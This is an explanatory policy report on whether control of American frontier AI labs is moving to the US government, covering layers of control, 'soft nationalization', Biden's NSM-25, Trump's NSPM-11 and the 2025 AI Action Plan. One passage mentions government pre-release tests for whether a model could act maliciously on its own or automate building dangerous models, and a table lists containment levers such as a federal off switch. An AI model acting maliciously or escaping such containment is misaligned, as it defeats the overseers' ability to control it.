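# Is control of American AI moving to the government? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

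## What would it mean for control of AI to move to the government?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems in the United States. Five of them are at or near the front: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Meta, the parent company of Facebook. People in the field call these companies frontier labs and the best current general-purpose models frontier models. Since 2024 the federal government has bought these models, tested some before launch, blacklisted one of the companies and discussed taking shares in the leading ones. Whether this amounts to a transfer of control depends on what control means.

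No single federal office is in charge of AI. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) buys models for military work. The Commerce Department writes the export rules for AI chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). A month later the Justice Department set up a task force with nearly the same name to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something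 called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Congress can write rules that bind every company.

### Owning a company and controlling it

Nationalization usually means that the government takes a company over: it owns the shares and it gives the orders. Either half can happen without the other. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, a newspaper column by a professor of business administration, mentions a proposal of each sort. Publicly held nonvoting shares would pass some of the AI companies' profits to citizens, and the public would then own a piece of OpenAI, say, with no vote on what OpenAI trains. A golden share would do the reverse. It is a special share that carries a veto over certain decisions, and its holder could stop a dangerous product while owning almost none of the company. (The TVA of the title is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that followed after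 Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and its factories. There the government has both the property and the command.)

### The five layers

Control over AI is easier to track if we divide it into five layers, because one layer can change hands without the others doing so.

Use covers who may run a finished model and for what purpose. A lab normally sets these rules in its terms of service. Anthropic, for example, bans the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

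Release covers whether and when a lab makes a model available, and to whom. In 2026 Anthropic made a model called Mythos available only to selected companies and organizations that look after critical software.

Training covers which models a lab builds, how large they are and how they behave. Computing infrastructure means the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and use models. Ownership means a lab's shares and any voting rights attached to them.

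These layers of control depend on each other. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, imagines the Pentagon forcing a lab to hand over an existing model on the Pentagon's terms. Within a quarter, that model is no longer among the best. The Pentagon then obtains the newest model without the old contractual limits, but the model refuses certain requests about targeting and intercepted messages because the lab trained it to. To remove those refusals, the Pentagon must order the lab to train a different model, and the law on that is unclear. The story is invented, but its reasoning is sound. If a government controls how a model is used but not how new ones are trained, its control loses value as the model becomes outdated.

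### Three models of who decides

Control of AI could take three forms. Under lab autonomy, the companies decide, and the government is a customer or an ordinary regulator. Under state command, the government decides, regardless of who owns the companies. Under fusion, the companies and the government depend on each other and decide together, so neither can easily act alone.

| Layer | Lab autonomy | Fusion | State command |
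| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The lab's terms bind every customer, the Pentagon included | Lab and agencies negotiate permitted uses, and each can hold up the other | The government sets permitted uses and the lab must allow them |
| Release | The lab picks the date and may invite agencies to test | Agencies test as a matter of routine, and both sides settle dates and safeguards | The lab needs a license, which the government can refuse |
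| Training | The lab chooses size, data and behavior | Lab and agencies agree on special versions for classified work and share the staff and facilities | The government approves, orders or forbids training runs |
| Computing infrastructure | The lab buys chips and power on the market under general rules | The government supplies land, permits or loans, and the lab supplies capacity in return | The government allocates chips and data centers |
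| Ownership | Private investors hold the votes | The government holds a minority stake, perhaps with a veto over a few decisions | Anything from no shares to all of them, since the orders bind either way |

The best time to see which arrangement holds is when a lab refuses something the government wants. If the government gives up or goes to another supplier, the lab has kept its autonomy. If the lab has to comply anyway, the government is in command. If neither can manage without the other and they bargain until they agree on terms, the two have fused. The same test applies when the lab wants something from the government, such as a power permit or permission to sell abroad.

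Control could move to the government at some layers of AI and not at others. The federal government already decides by law which advanced chips may go to China, but it has no comparable power over what American labs train on those chips in the United States.

### Four questions for every event

Announcements about AI and government tend to sound larger than they are. Four questions cut them to size:

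- Which layer does the event touch?
- Does it bind by law, by contract or by voluntary promise?
- Has the government used the power, threatened to use it, or only announced it?
- Who asked for it?

The layer matters because a huge sum spent on data centers may leave every decision about models where it was.

The consequences of breaking an obligation depend on whether it is a pledge, a contract or a statute. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on self-regulation. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have an independent oversight committee meet by January 31, 2027, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that misses the January deadline would not be breaking a law. Contracts are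 stronger because a company that breaks one can lose money or be sued, but they expire and bind only the companies that sign them, whereas a statute also applies to companies that never agreed to it.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary route for labs to give the government early access to new models. But *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis in The Cairo Review from the same summer, cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access from them. If companies feel unable to refuse, the arrangement is somewhere between voluntary and compulsory.

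The distinction between using a power and threatening to use it came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give national-defense orders priority, but in the end it formally found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk instead. Threats deserve some weight even when nobody carries them out, because a company may give in before the government acts, and the company's next actions are the evidence of whether it did. Announcements deserve less weight. When the Justice Department announced its task force, it named two leaders and a mission, which did not yet give it power over any lab.

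If AI companies asked the government to take control, that would be very different from a seizure, even if the statute read the same. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. He also listed measures for Congress to consider, including independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that giants can afford and startups can't. If Congress did pass such a law, power would move to the state at the request of the companies that lose it, and perhaps to their commercial benefit. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject,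 Congress had passed nothing.

A maker of artillery shells shows how the layers and questions work together. Private shareholders own the company and keep the profit. The Army writes the specification for the shell, inspects the production line and rejects what fails. The company can't sell shells to the public, and it needs a license to sell them abroad. In an emergency the president can move the Army's order ahead of everyone else's. Sometimes the Army owns the factory and pays the company to run it. So the government decides on use, release, design (the nearest thing here to training) and sometimes infrastructure. Export and priority rules bind the company by law, and the specification binds it by contract. The government exercises most of these powers every working day. The company asked for this arrangement when it bid for the work. The arrangement is close to state command, but nobody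 would call it nationalization, because the government holds no shares.

According to the Cairo Review analysis, the frontier labs will probably end up close to this example, with private ownership, public dependence, security clearances, mandatory reporting, and government priority in a crisis.

### The case for "soft nationalization"

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI policy, called this kind of gradual direction from outside "soft nationalization". The term covers the many ways a government can gain control over a company's direction and products without full ownership. The group uses "total nationalization" for turning a private industry into a public asset that the government fully owns and controls.

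The argument has four steps. Private American labs lead the field and will probably be among the first to build transformative AI. Such AI will matter for cyberwarfare, weapons and the balance of power. The US government has treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades. It will therefore seek more control over the labs gradually, in response to alarming events, and will take them over outright only if all milder measures fail.

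The argument is useful because it lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to drastic. The last column below sorts the sets by the layer they mainly affect.

| Set of levers | Mild end | Drastic end | Main layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Monitoring of key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab | Training, release |
| Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Government choice of executives | All but ownership |
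| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency | Use, training |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on training beyond a threshold | Training |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | Government as sole distributor | Release, use |
| Deployment | Reports on how people use a model | Government control of every use | Use |
| Computing | Reports on chips and clusters | Public ownership of major clusters | Infrastructure |
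| Personnel | Security clearances | Government assignment of key staff | Training |
| Research | Classification of some findings | Government ownership of inventions | Training |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory outside audits | Infrastructure |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch | Training, use |
| Shareholding | A stake of 10 to 25 percent | Full buyout | Ownership |
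| Profits and taxes | Limits on shifting profit abroad | Capped returns or compulsory profit-sharing | Ownership |

Only the last two rows concern who holds the shares or takes the profit, so a reader who looks for nationalization only in share registers would miss the other eleven.

Convergence Analysis was arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted that the government would soon gather frontier AI research into a project modeled on the Manhattan Project. The group thought this unlikely, mainly because the government could get most of what it wanted more cheaply by using policy levers. It also gave several other reasons. The industry had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over a trillion dollars and had built AI into the rest of their business, so removing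 the lab would harm the whole company. Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, was worth about three trillion dollars, and nobody had a feasible way for the government to buy it. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. Even in the group's most extreme scenario, set in 2035, the government buys out one biotech startup and leaves the AI labs in private hands.

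The idea of soft nationalization is weakest when applied to mild measures. Most American industries undergo inspections, file reports and hold government contracts, and no one says the state has softly nationalized them. Readers made this point when the argument first appeared, and the group conceded that the label fits the milder levers badly. If any contract counts, soft nationalization was already under way in 2024 and no evidence could ever refute it. Writers also use the term differently. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, which are only a small part of the table above. He opposes both hard and soft nationalization because he thinks both start from the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. It seems safest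 to reserve the phrase for cases in which the government gains a power over the lab that it doesn't have over companies in general.

A second objection is to the case against a Manhattan Project. Cost and legal difficulty are good reasons for a government not to start one if it sees AI as an important industry, but they might matter little to a government that had come to believe superintelligence was near and dangerous. Defenders of the soft version answer that even an alarmed government wants control over weapons, hacking and China's access, and that owning the company adds little to that control. I can't settle this from the 2024 argument alone.

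### Will AI go the way of nuclear technology?

Other writers expect the government to end up in charge of AI because, in their view, it has always taken charge of such technologies. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint from March 2026, finds that nuclear technology, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography all came under government authority in their national-security uses, though by different routes, and expects AI to be no exception. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and wants the government to take over the companies, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

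Grogan predicts government control only over strategic applications of AI, and expressly not ownership of the underlying science. His claim is about how AI is used, so it could come true in full while the labs still decided what to train and when to sell it. Cryptography, one of his own examples, fits the claim poorly. Washington classed it as a munition and demanded access to the keys, but as Grogan himself says, the technology spread beyond the regulators' reach. Nuclear technology is also a poor starting point, because the American government built the first bomb itself and never had to take the technology away from anyone.

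The comparison works much better for computing infrastructure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that frontier training needs huge, expensive, visible facilities and a steady supply of chips that very few firms can make. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for the goods watched by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports. He estimated that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants supply, which would be very hard to hide. A government could therefore make access to chips depend on good behavior, and Belfield describes how its demands might grow from notice of a training run, to a risk assessment, to prior approval.

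This argument assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power, and Belfield says his scenarios lose much of their force if that assumption fails. He proposes licensing and a partnership between allied governments and companies, not seizure, and notes that governments already regulate drugs, chemicals and arms in similar ways.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons outright. He argues that his chips are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs. He has an interest in selling chips, but the difference he describes is real. The Cairo Review analysis adds that lab leaders who talk about AI in nuclear terms are themselves making the case for state control.

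One can also expect more state involvement without relying on a historical law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a future in which the government leaves the labs largely alone with one in which it runs a national AI project. Barnett and Scher had seen no credible account of how the hands-off arrangement could last, since governments will want more say as AI gains military and economic importance. They also regard a national project as dangerous, so they aren't forecasting what they hope for.

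### Where AI differs from bombs and shells

Five features of the industry matter to both arguments: private investors fund it, labs compete with each other, its models are used commercially, anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it, and employees take their knowledge with them when they leave.

Private investment makes it very expensive for the government to buy a lab. Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $81.3 billion on November 18, 2026, according to Day (2026), *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, a polemic against the closed labs. But a lab's dependence on investors can also help the government gain control. In jhallard's scenario, a public fight with Washington frightens investors, the lab's valuation drops, and it can no longer raise the money for the computing it has promised to buy. Its failure would hurt the whole sector, so the government guarantees its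 debts and takes board seats in return. This has not happened so far. Nine months after the Pentagon blacklisted it, Anthropic held what Day calls the largest share sale on record. That is only one case, though, and the Pentagon had not forced the company to retrain anything.

Rivalry between labs gives the government more control over how AI is used but less over how it is trained. If a lab refuses to cooperate, the government can drop it and hire a competitor, which it could not do with a single supplier. But if it pressures one lab hard enough to slow it down, the others take the lead within weeks, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

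Commercial use is the clearest difference between AI and munitions. A shell maker depends on one buyer, while OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, by Grogan's account, chiefly from consumers and businesses. A threat to cancel a government contract puts less pressure on such a company, unless the government can also scare off its other customers. A lab that worked only for the state would also lose what those customers contribute to its next model. jhallard describes how their questions, complaints and preferences become training material, and how their payments help the lab raise money for the model.

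Software also spreads more easily than enriched uranium. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the models. Grogan sees this as an opportunity for the state, since a government that has the weights doesn't need a company's permission to use the model. How much this helps depends on how good open models are. Grogan believes they had already caught up with the best models. But Chinese institutions produce most of the leading open models, and jhallard estimated that the leading American labs were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors in early 2026. A gap of that size may not matter for routine military work, but it could matter for hacking and defending against it.

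The labs' strongest protection is their staff's knowledge. jhallard says that no reliable recipe exists for a frontier model. Much depends on the judgment of particular researchers. Many are already rich, and they can change employers freely because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Meta hired star researchers with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had not returned to the front when he wrote. A government can replace a chief executive, but it can't make researchers work 80-hour weeks for a boss they despise. It would also struggle to notice if they stopped working that hard, because the labs understand their technology better than regulators do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* treats this gap as a danger in itself.

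These features fit the gradual account better than the Manhattan Project, and the nuclear comparison holds mainly for chips and military use. The government would find training hardest to command.

That last judgment may not stay true. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard, who argues that staff have leverage, thinks automation could take it away. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, but one with 15 executives and largely automated research would look much more like a defense contractor, which Washington has decades of practice in managing. A government that waited for that might get control of training without seizing a company.

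## What did the 2024 national security memorandum change, and what became of it?

If the government were gradually taking control of the AI labs, presidents' orders to their own agencies should show it. President Biden issued a long set of such orders on October 24, 2024, when he signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. A section of Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that he had signed a year earlier, required a memorandum on military and intelligence uses, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

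Biden started from the premise that the newest advances in AI had come mostly from outside the government. Private companies held much of the computing power and expertise, so agencies that wanted frontier AI would have to get it from outsiders.

### What Biden ordered, and whom the orders bound

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office now called CAISI, the government's main point of contact for labs that were willing to have their models tested. Within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation", the institute had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Its staff would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. They would send the results and any suggested fixes to the developer and to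 the president's national security adviser. The deadline applied only to the institute, and a lab could decline the test or ignore the suggestions.

Other agencies were to run the tests that need classified knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, had 120 days to develop the ability to quickly test how much a model could help hackers. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks, although Biden told it only to "seek to develop" the ability. The department then had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. For chemical and biological weapons, the agencies had to deliver a roadmap by day 210 and a pilot project by day 270. These tests were also voluntary for the labs.

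Biden also ordered help against espionage, without requiring any lab to accept a security standard in return. White House and intelligence staff had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, so that agencies would get better at spotting foreign threats to AI developers and chipmakers. Within 180 days, the intelligence agencies had to list the weak points in the AI supply chain that a foreign state could disrupt.

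One order in this part relied on legal power over private business. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block a deal on its advice. Biden told the committee to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques or model weights. The order affects the ownership layer, but only for foreign investors, and the government already had this power.

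The memorandum also ordered changes to the government's own purchasing and hiring. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 30 days to set up a working group and 210 days to send proposals to the council that writes federal purchasing rules. The proposals were meant to speed up buying while keeping safety checks, and to make bidding simpler for companies without experienced contracting staff. Departments had 120 days to find ways to train their people in AI, and they had to revise their recruitment policies, with no deadline. Biden also declared it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreign AI experts into the country, and gave officials 90 days to meet about faster visas.

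The rules on what agencies could do with AI are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Under it, agencies could not use AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress speech or access to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion or similar traits
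- infer a person's emotional state from personal data without a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometrics alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports that rest solely on AI without warning the reader
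- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

These bans are weaker than they look. Two cover only conduct that was already unlawful, and the ones on casualty estimates and intelligence reports only set conditions. Autonomous weapons aren't on the list, because Biden left them to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Real-time tracking of individuals by biometrics alone was classed as "high-impact", a less restricted category that agencies could go ahead with after a risk assessment, realistic tests and some other safeguards. Agencies were therefore not completely barred from the two uses that Anthropic forbids its customers, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, although the first ban would cover some surveillance.

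Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and a governance board, and 180 days to begin applying the safeguards for high-impact uses. The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but could not waive a prohibition.

Neither NSM-25 nor the framework bound companies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes NSM-25 as applying primarily to the government, and the database classes the framework the same way. Only an agency's superiors could hold it to either document, because Biden stated in both that they gave nobody a right to enforce them in court.

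### What survived the change of president

Biden left office 88 days after he signed the memorandum, so most of its orders depended on whether his successor chose to enforce them. Only the tasks with deadlines of 30, 45 or 60 days fell due while he was president. The 90-day tasks fell due two days after Donald Trump's inauguration, the 180-day tasks on April 22, 2025, and the first progress reports on July 21.

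The testing order was the easiest to meet, because the institute was already doing the work. By the end of 2024 it and its British counterpart had published results from pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so strictly speaking only o1 counts toward the target of two. The framework also came out on schedule, the same day as the memorandum. Outsiders have much less evidence about the classified work. Biden asked seven departments and offices to report to the president on what they had done, but he did not require anyone to publish the reports.

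Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, January 20, 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The review covered NSM-25, since Biden had written it to fulfil the revoked order. But Trump did not repeal the memorandum, and it formally remained in effect for another sixteen months.

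Trump's revocation of the 2023 order mattered more to the labs than any change to NSM-25 could have, because the order imposed a duty on them. In the order, Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest training runs and share their safety test results with the government. This was a compulsory federal claim on AI training, though only for information. NSM-25, which Trump left in place, imposed no requirements on the labs.

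Even an order that stays in force may not change much inside an agency. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon was following the six tenets for responsible AI it had adopted in a 2021 memo. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it went into use. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

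Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the 2021 departmental memo, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". NSM-25 carried more authority because it came from a president, but that president left office in January 2025.

### The directive of June 5, 2026

Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), three days after he signed the executive order on voluntary early access to new models. Near the end of its third section, NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 in full, along with "associated guidance". That phrase covers the guidance that agencies wrote under NSM-25 and, on a natural reading, the framework with its nine prohibitions.

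| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Voluntary tests of frontier models, led by the Commerce Department, with classified tests elsewhere | Standard test methods from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for national security uses; no task for Commerce |
| Protection from spies | Review of intelligence priorities, list of weak points, closer look at foreign investors | Partnerships with "willing" companies, including shared threat intelligence and help in vetting staff |
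| Buying | Simpler, faster and more competitive procurement | Rapid adoption of the newest models from multiple vendors |
| A supplier's power over a system in use | No rule | No company may be able to block, disable or secretly alter it |
| Suppliers that go against policy | No rule | Agencies end their contracts, with waivers of up to a year |
| Forbidden uses | Nine listed uses, with extra safeguards for high-impact ones | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance; further rules to follow |
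| Autonomous weapons | Existing Pentagon directive applies | Pentagon must update the directive within 90 days |
| Talent | Faster hiring, and easier entry for foreign experts | Faster hiring, and a reserve of outside experts |

The rows on suppliers are the new part. Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether the exception for approval applies to all of these actions or only to material changes. In the White House's own statement, quoted in *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026), the exception for prior approval applies to all of them.

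The key word in the rule is "capability," because a lab that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, whatever it has promised. Taken literally, the rule pushes agencies toward copies that run where the lab can't access them. Such a copy would still go out of date, as in jhallard's scenario.

It is harder to say how Trump's text treats usage limits, because it never mentions them. A clause forbidding a use does not physically stop an agency, so it is doubtful that the clause counts as a capability to prevent use. A model that its developer trained to refuse a request is nearer to being one. The provision that comes closest to governing training requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "steerable", meaning that its internal behavior can be shaped toward a given set of objectives. An agency could argue that a model with fixed refusals fails this standard, and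 the lab would then have to retrain the model or lose the sale.

Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the directive's policies. They can end a contract for default, if the company has broken it, or for convenience, which doesn't require a breach. The rule also covers subcontracts, so it applies to a lab that supplies an agency through a cloud provider. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

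This clause is usually described as punishing labs for restricting government use. The editors' introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes it that way and links it to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its two usage limits. The timing makes that link hard to doubt. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, stays closer to the text and describes the clause as covering conduct inconsistent with administration policy. That covers more than usage limits and is vaguer, so a supplier is less sure what would lose it the contract.

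Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to change their purchasing so that they could adopt models from several vendors. Biden had also wanted many suppliers, to promote competition and access, while Trump wants to prevent any one company from holding up a mission. This rule conflicts with the one on supplier conduct, because each frontier lab that agencies drop for bad conduct makes them more dependent on the remaining ones. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote one of the Council's two assessments, asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

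The public text has no counterpart to Biden's rule that humans stay in the loop for nuclear weapons. Other rules may still require it, and Trump also ordered a classified annex. His new policy on how agencies govern their AI and the update of the autonomous-weapons directive were both due on September 3, 2026. No news report of a revised weapons directive had surfaced by early December. In the meantime, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new command for autonomous warfare, KJZZ reported.

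Observers disagree about how much changed. One view, summed up in the headline of Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), is that the government used to put governance first and now puts speed of adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, goes further and calls the passages on constitutional rights lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz sees more continuity than change, mainly because both presidents kept human commanders responsible for what AI does. He doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

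Horowitz and the privacy advocates are partly talking about different things. He is right about accountability inside the military, and they are right about specific prohibitions, since a shorter and vaguer list replaced a public list of nine. The largest change for the labs, which neither side dwells on, is that in 2026 the government made demands of its suppliers about who controls a system after the sale, which it had not done in 2024.

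### Did state direction begin in 2024?

NSM-25 can be read as the beginning of state direction. Biden gave the labs a standing counterpart in the government and built up the ability of the NSA and the Energy Department to test their models for weapons-related skills. He made protecting the labs' secrets a task for intelligence agencies. He also told agencies to make public investments in strategic AI technologies under existing powers, and to assess whether they needed new powers. On this view, it matters little that testing was voluntary, because a government must understand a model before it can give sensible orders about it, and officials can easily make tests compulsory later, once they have the staff and the laboratories.

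The other reading is that Biden was trying to make the government a better customer. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024), published the day of the signing, reports that the memorandum ordered agencies to buy the most powerful AI systems for tasks such as cybersecurity and logistics. Nearly every deadline applied to government officials. If a lab and an agency disagreed about a test or a suggested fix, the lab had the final say. Judged by who prevails when a lab refuses, the memorandum left labs autonomous at every layer except foreign investment, so the customer reading fits its text better.

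Later events also count against the first reading. If NSM-25 had been the foundation of state direction, one would expect Trump to have built on its testing system. Instead, his directive is not addressed to the Commerce Department and gives it no task. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer and the author of the Council's other assessment, describes the change as bringing testing in-house and making assurance a contract term.

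Nguyen argues that being a customer has left the government dependent, for its national security work, on technology that it did not design, can't replicate and can't easily give up. In his account, it couldn't outbuild the labs, so it created leverage over them, with large contracts and security partnerships as the reward and termination as the penalty. If he is right, the demands of 2026 grew out of the purchasing that Biden had encouraged, because an agency that barely uses AI has no reason to worry about a supplier shutting it off. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly read Trump's directive as an attempt to redefine the relationship between the government and the frontier labs.

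Unlike command, this leverage works only through a lab's sales to national security agencies, so a lab that can do without those sales can keep its terms. The same directive promises security help to companies willing to accept it, which is closer to fusion.

It also doesn't settle what an agency may lawfully do with a model after a lab's own limits are gone. Nguyen says that line could be drawn by the lab, the executive through its own reading of "lawful", the courts, or Congress. He wants Congress to do it by writing the main parts of the directive, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, into the yearly defense and intelligence bills. Otherwise the rules on suppliers are about as durable as NSM-25 was. A later president could withdraw them in a sentence, although clauses already in agency contracts would last until those contracts ended or the parties changed them.

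## Did the 2025 AI Action Plan loosen or tighten the government's hold?

Before NSPM-11, the Trump administration's fullest statement on the AI industry was *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has the text. The plan has three pillars. The innovation pillar covers regulation, open models, research, worker training and the government's own use of AI. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity, and the diplomacy and security pillar covers exports, chip controls and tests for dangerous abilities.

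Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan came out. They sped up data-center permits, set up an export program and put conditions on the AI that agencies buy. In December 2025 he added an order against state AI laws.

### Sorting the recommendations

The plan contains 103 recommendations, one of which appears twice: 58 on innovation, 29 on infrastructure and 16 on diplomacy and security. The table sorts them by how each would affect AI companies and their suppliers if agencies carried it out. A recommendation counts as loosening if it would remove a rule, speed up a permit or help open models. It counts as tightening if it would give federal agencies more say over what companies sell, who may buy it, who examines it or who gets computing power first.

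| Direction | What the White House recommended | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loosening | Review and repeal federal rules, reopen consumer-protection cases, discourage strict state laws | 5 |
| Loosening | Support open models and wider access to computing | 5 |
| Loosening | Let companies try out AI under relaxed rules | 1 |
| Loosening | Speed up data-center permits and offer federal land | 6 |
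| Loosening | Remove extra conditions from chip-factory subsidies | 1 |
| Tightening | Buy only from developers whose models are free of ideological bias | 1 |
| Tightening | Arrange priority computing for the Pentagon in an emergency | 1 |
| Tightening | Test models for national security risks | 5, including the duplicate |
| Tightening | Work with labs against hackers and disloyal insiders | 1 |
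| Tightening | Select and support AI export packages | 1 |
| Tightening | Strengthen export controls on chips and related technology, and bring allies into line | 7 |
| Tightening | Keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | 1 |
| Neither | Research, data sets, worker training, the power grid, the government's own use of AI and other matters | 68 |

In total, 18 recommendations loosen the government's hold and 17 tighten it. Someone else might classify a few differently. For example, I counted as "neither" the recommendation that the Commerce Department delete references to misinformation and diversity from its voluntary guide to AI risk. But no reasonable sorting makes the plan purely deregulatory, and two-thirds of its recommendations hardly affect who controls the labs.

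All 18 of the plan's loosening recommendations come under innovation or infrastructure, while 13 of the 17 tightening ones come under diplomacy and security. Eight of the 17 concern technology that crosses the border, mostly exported chips. Only nine bear directly on what American AI companies do at home or sell abroad, and as written, each of those nine lets the company decline. Agencies would test models "in partnership with" developers, companies could choose whether to apply for export support, and a lab that dislikes the terms of a federal purchase could sell to someone else.

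The White House explicitly left one part of control to developers, writing in the plan's passage on open models that whether and how to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer".

The plan's most coercive-sounding item concerns the Pentagon's access to computing power. The White House recommended that the Pentagon seek agreements with cloud companies that would put in writing its priority access to commercial cloud computing in a crisis. Defense One (2025) reported that the plan itself grants this access, but the plan only recommends seeking the agreements. Since the president can already claim priority under the Defense Production Act, the agreements would mainly settle in advance how much capacity the Pentagon gets and how quickly. They would be useful in a war but would not give the Pentagon a say over what runs on the chips in peacetime.

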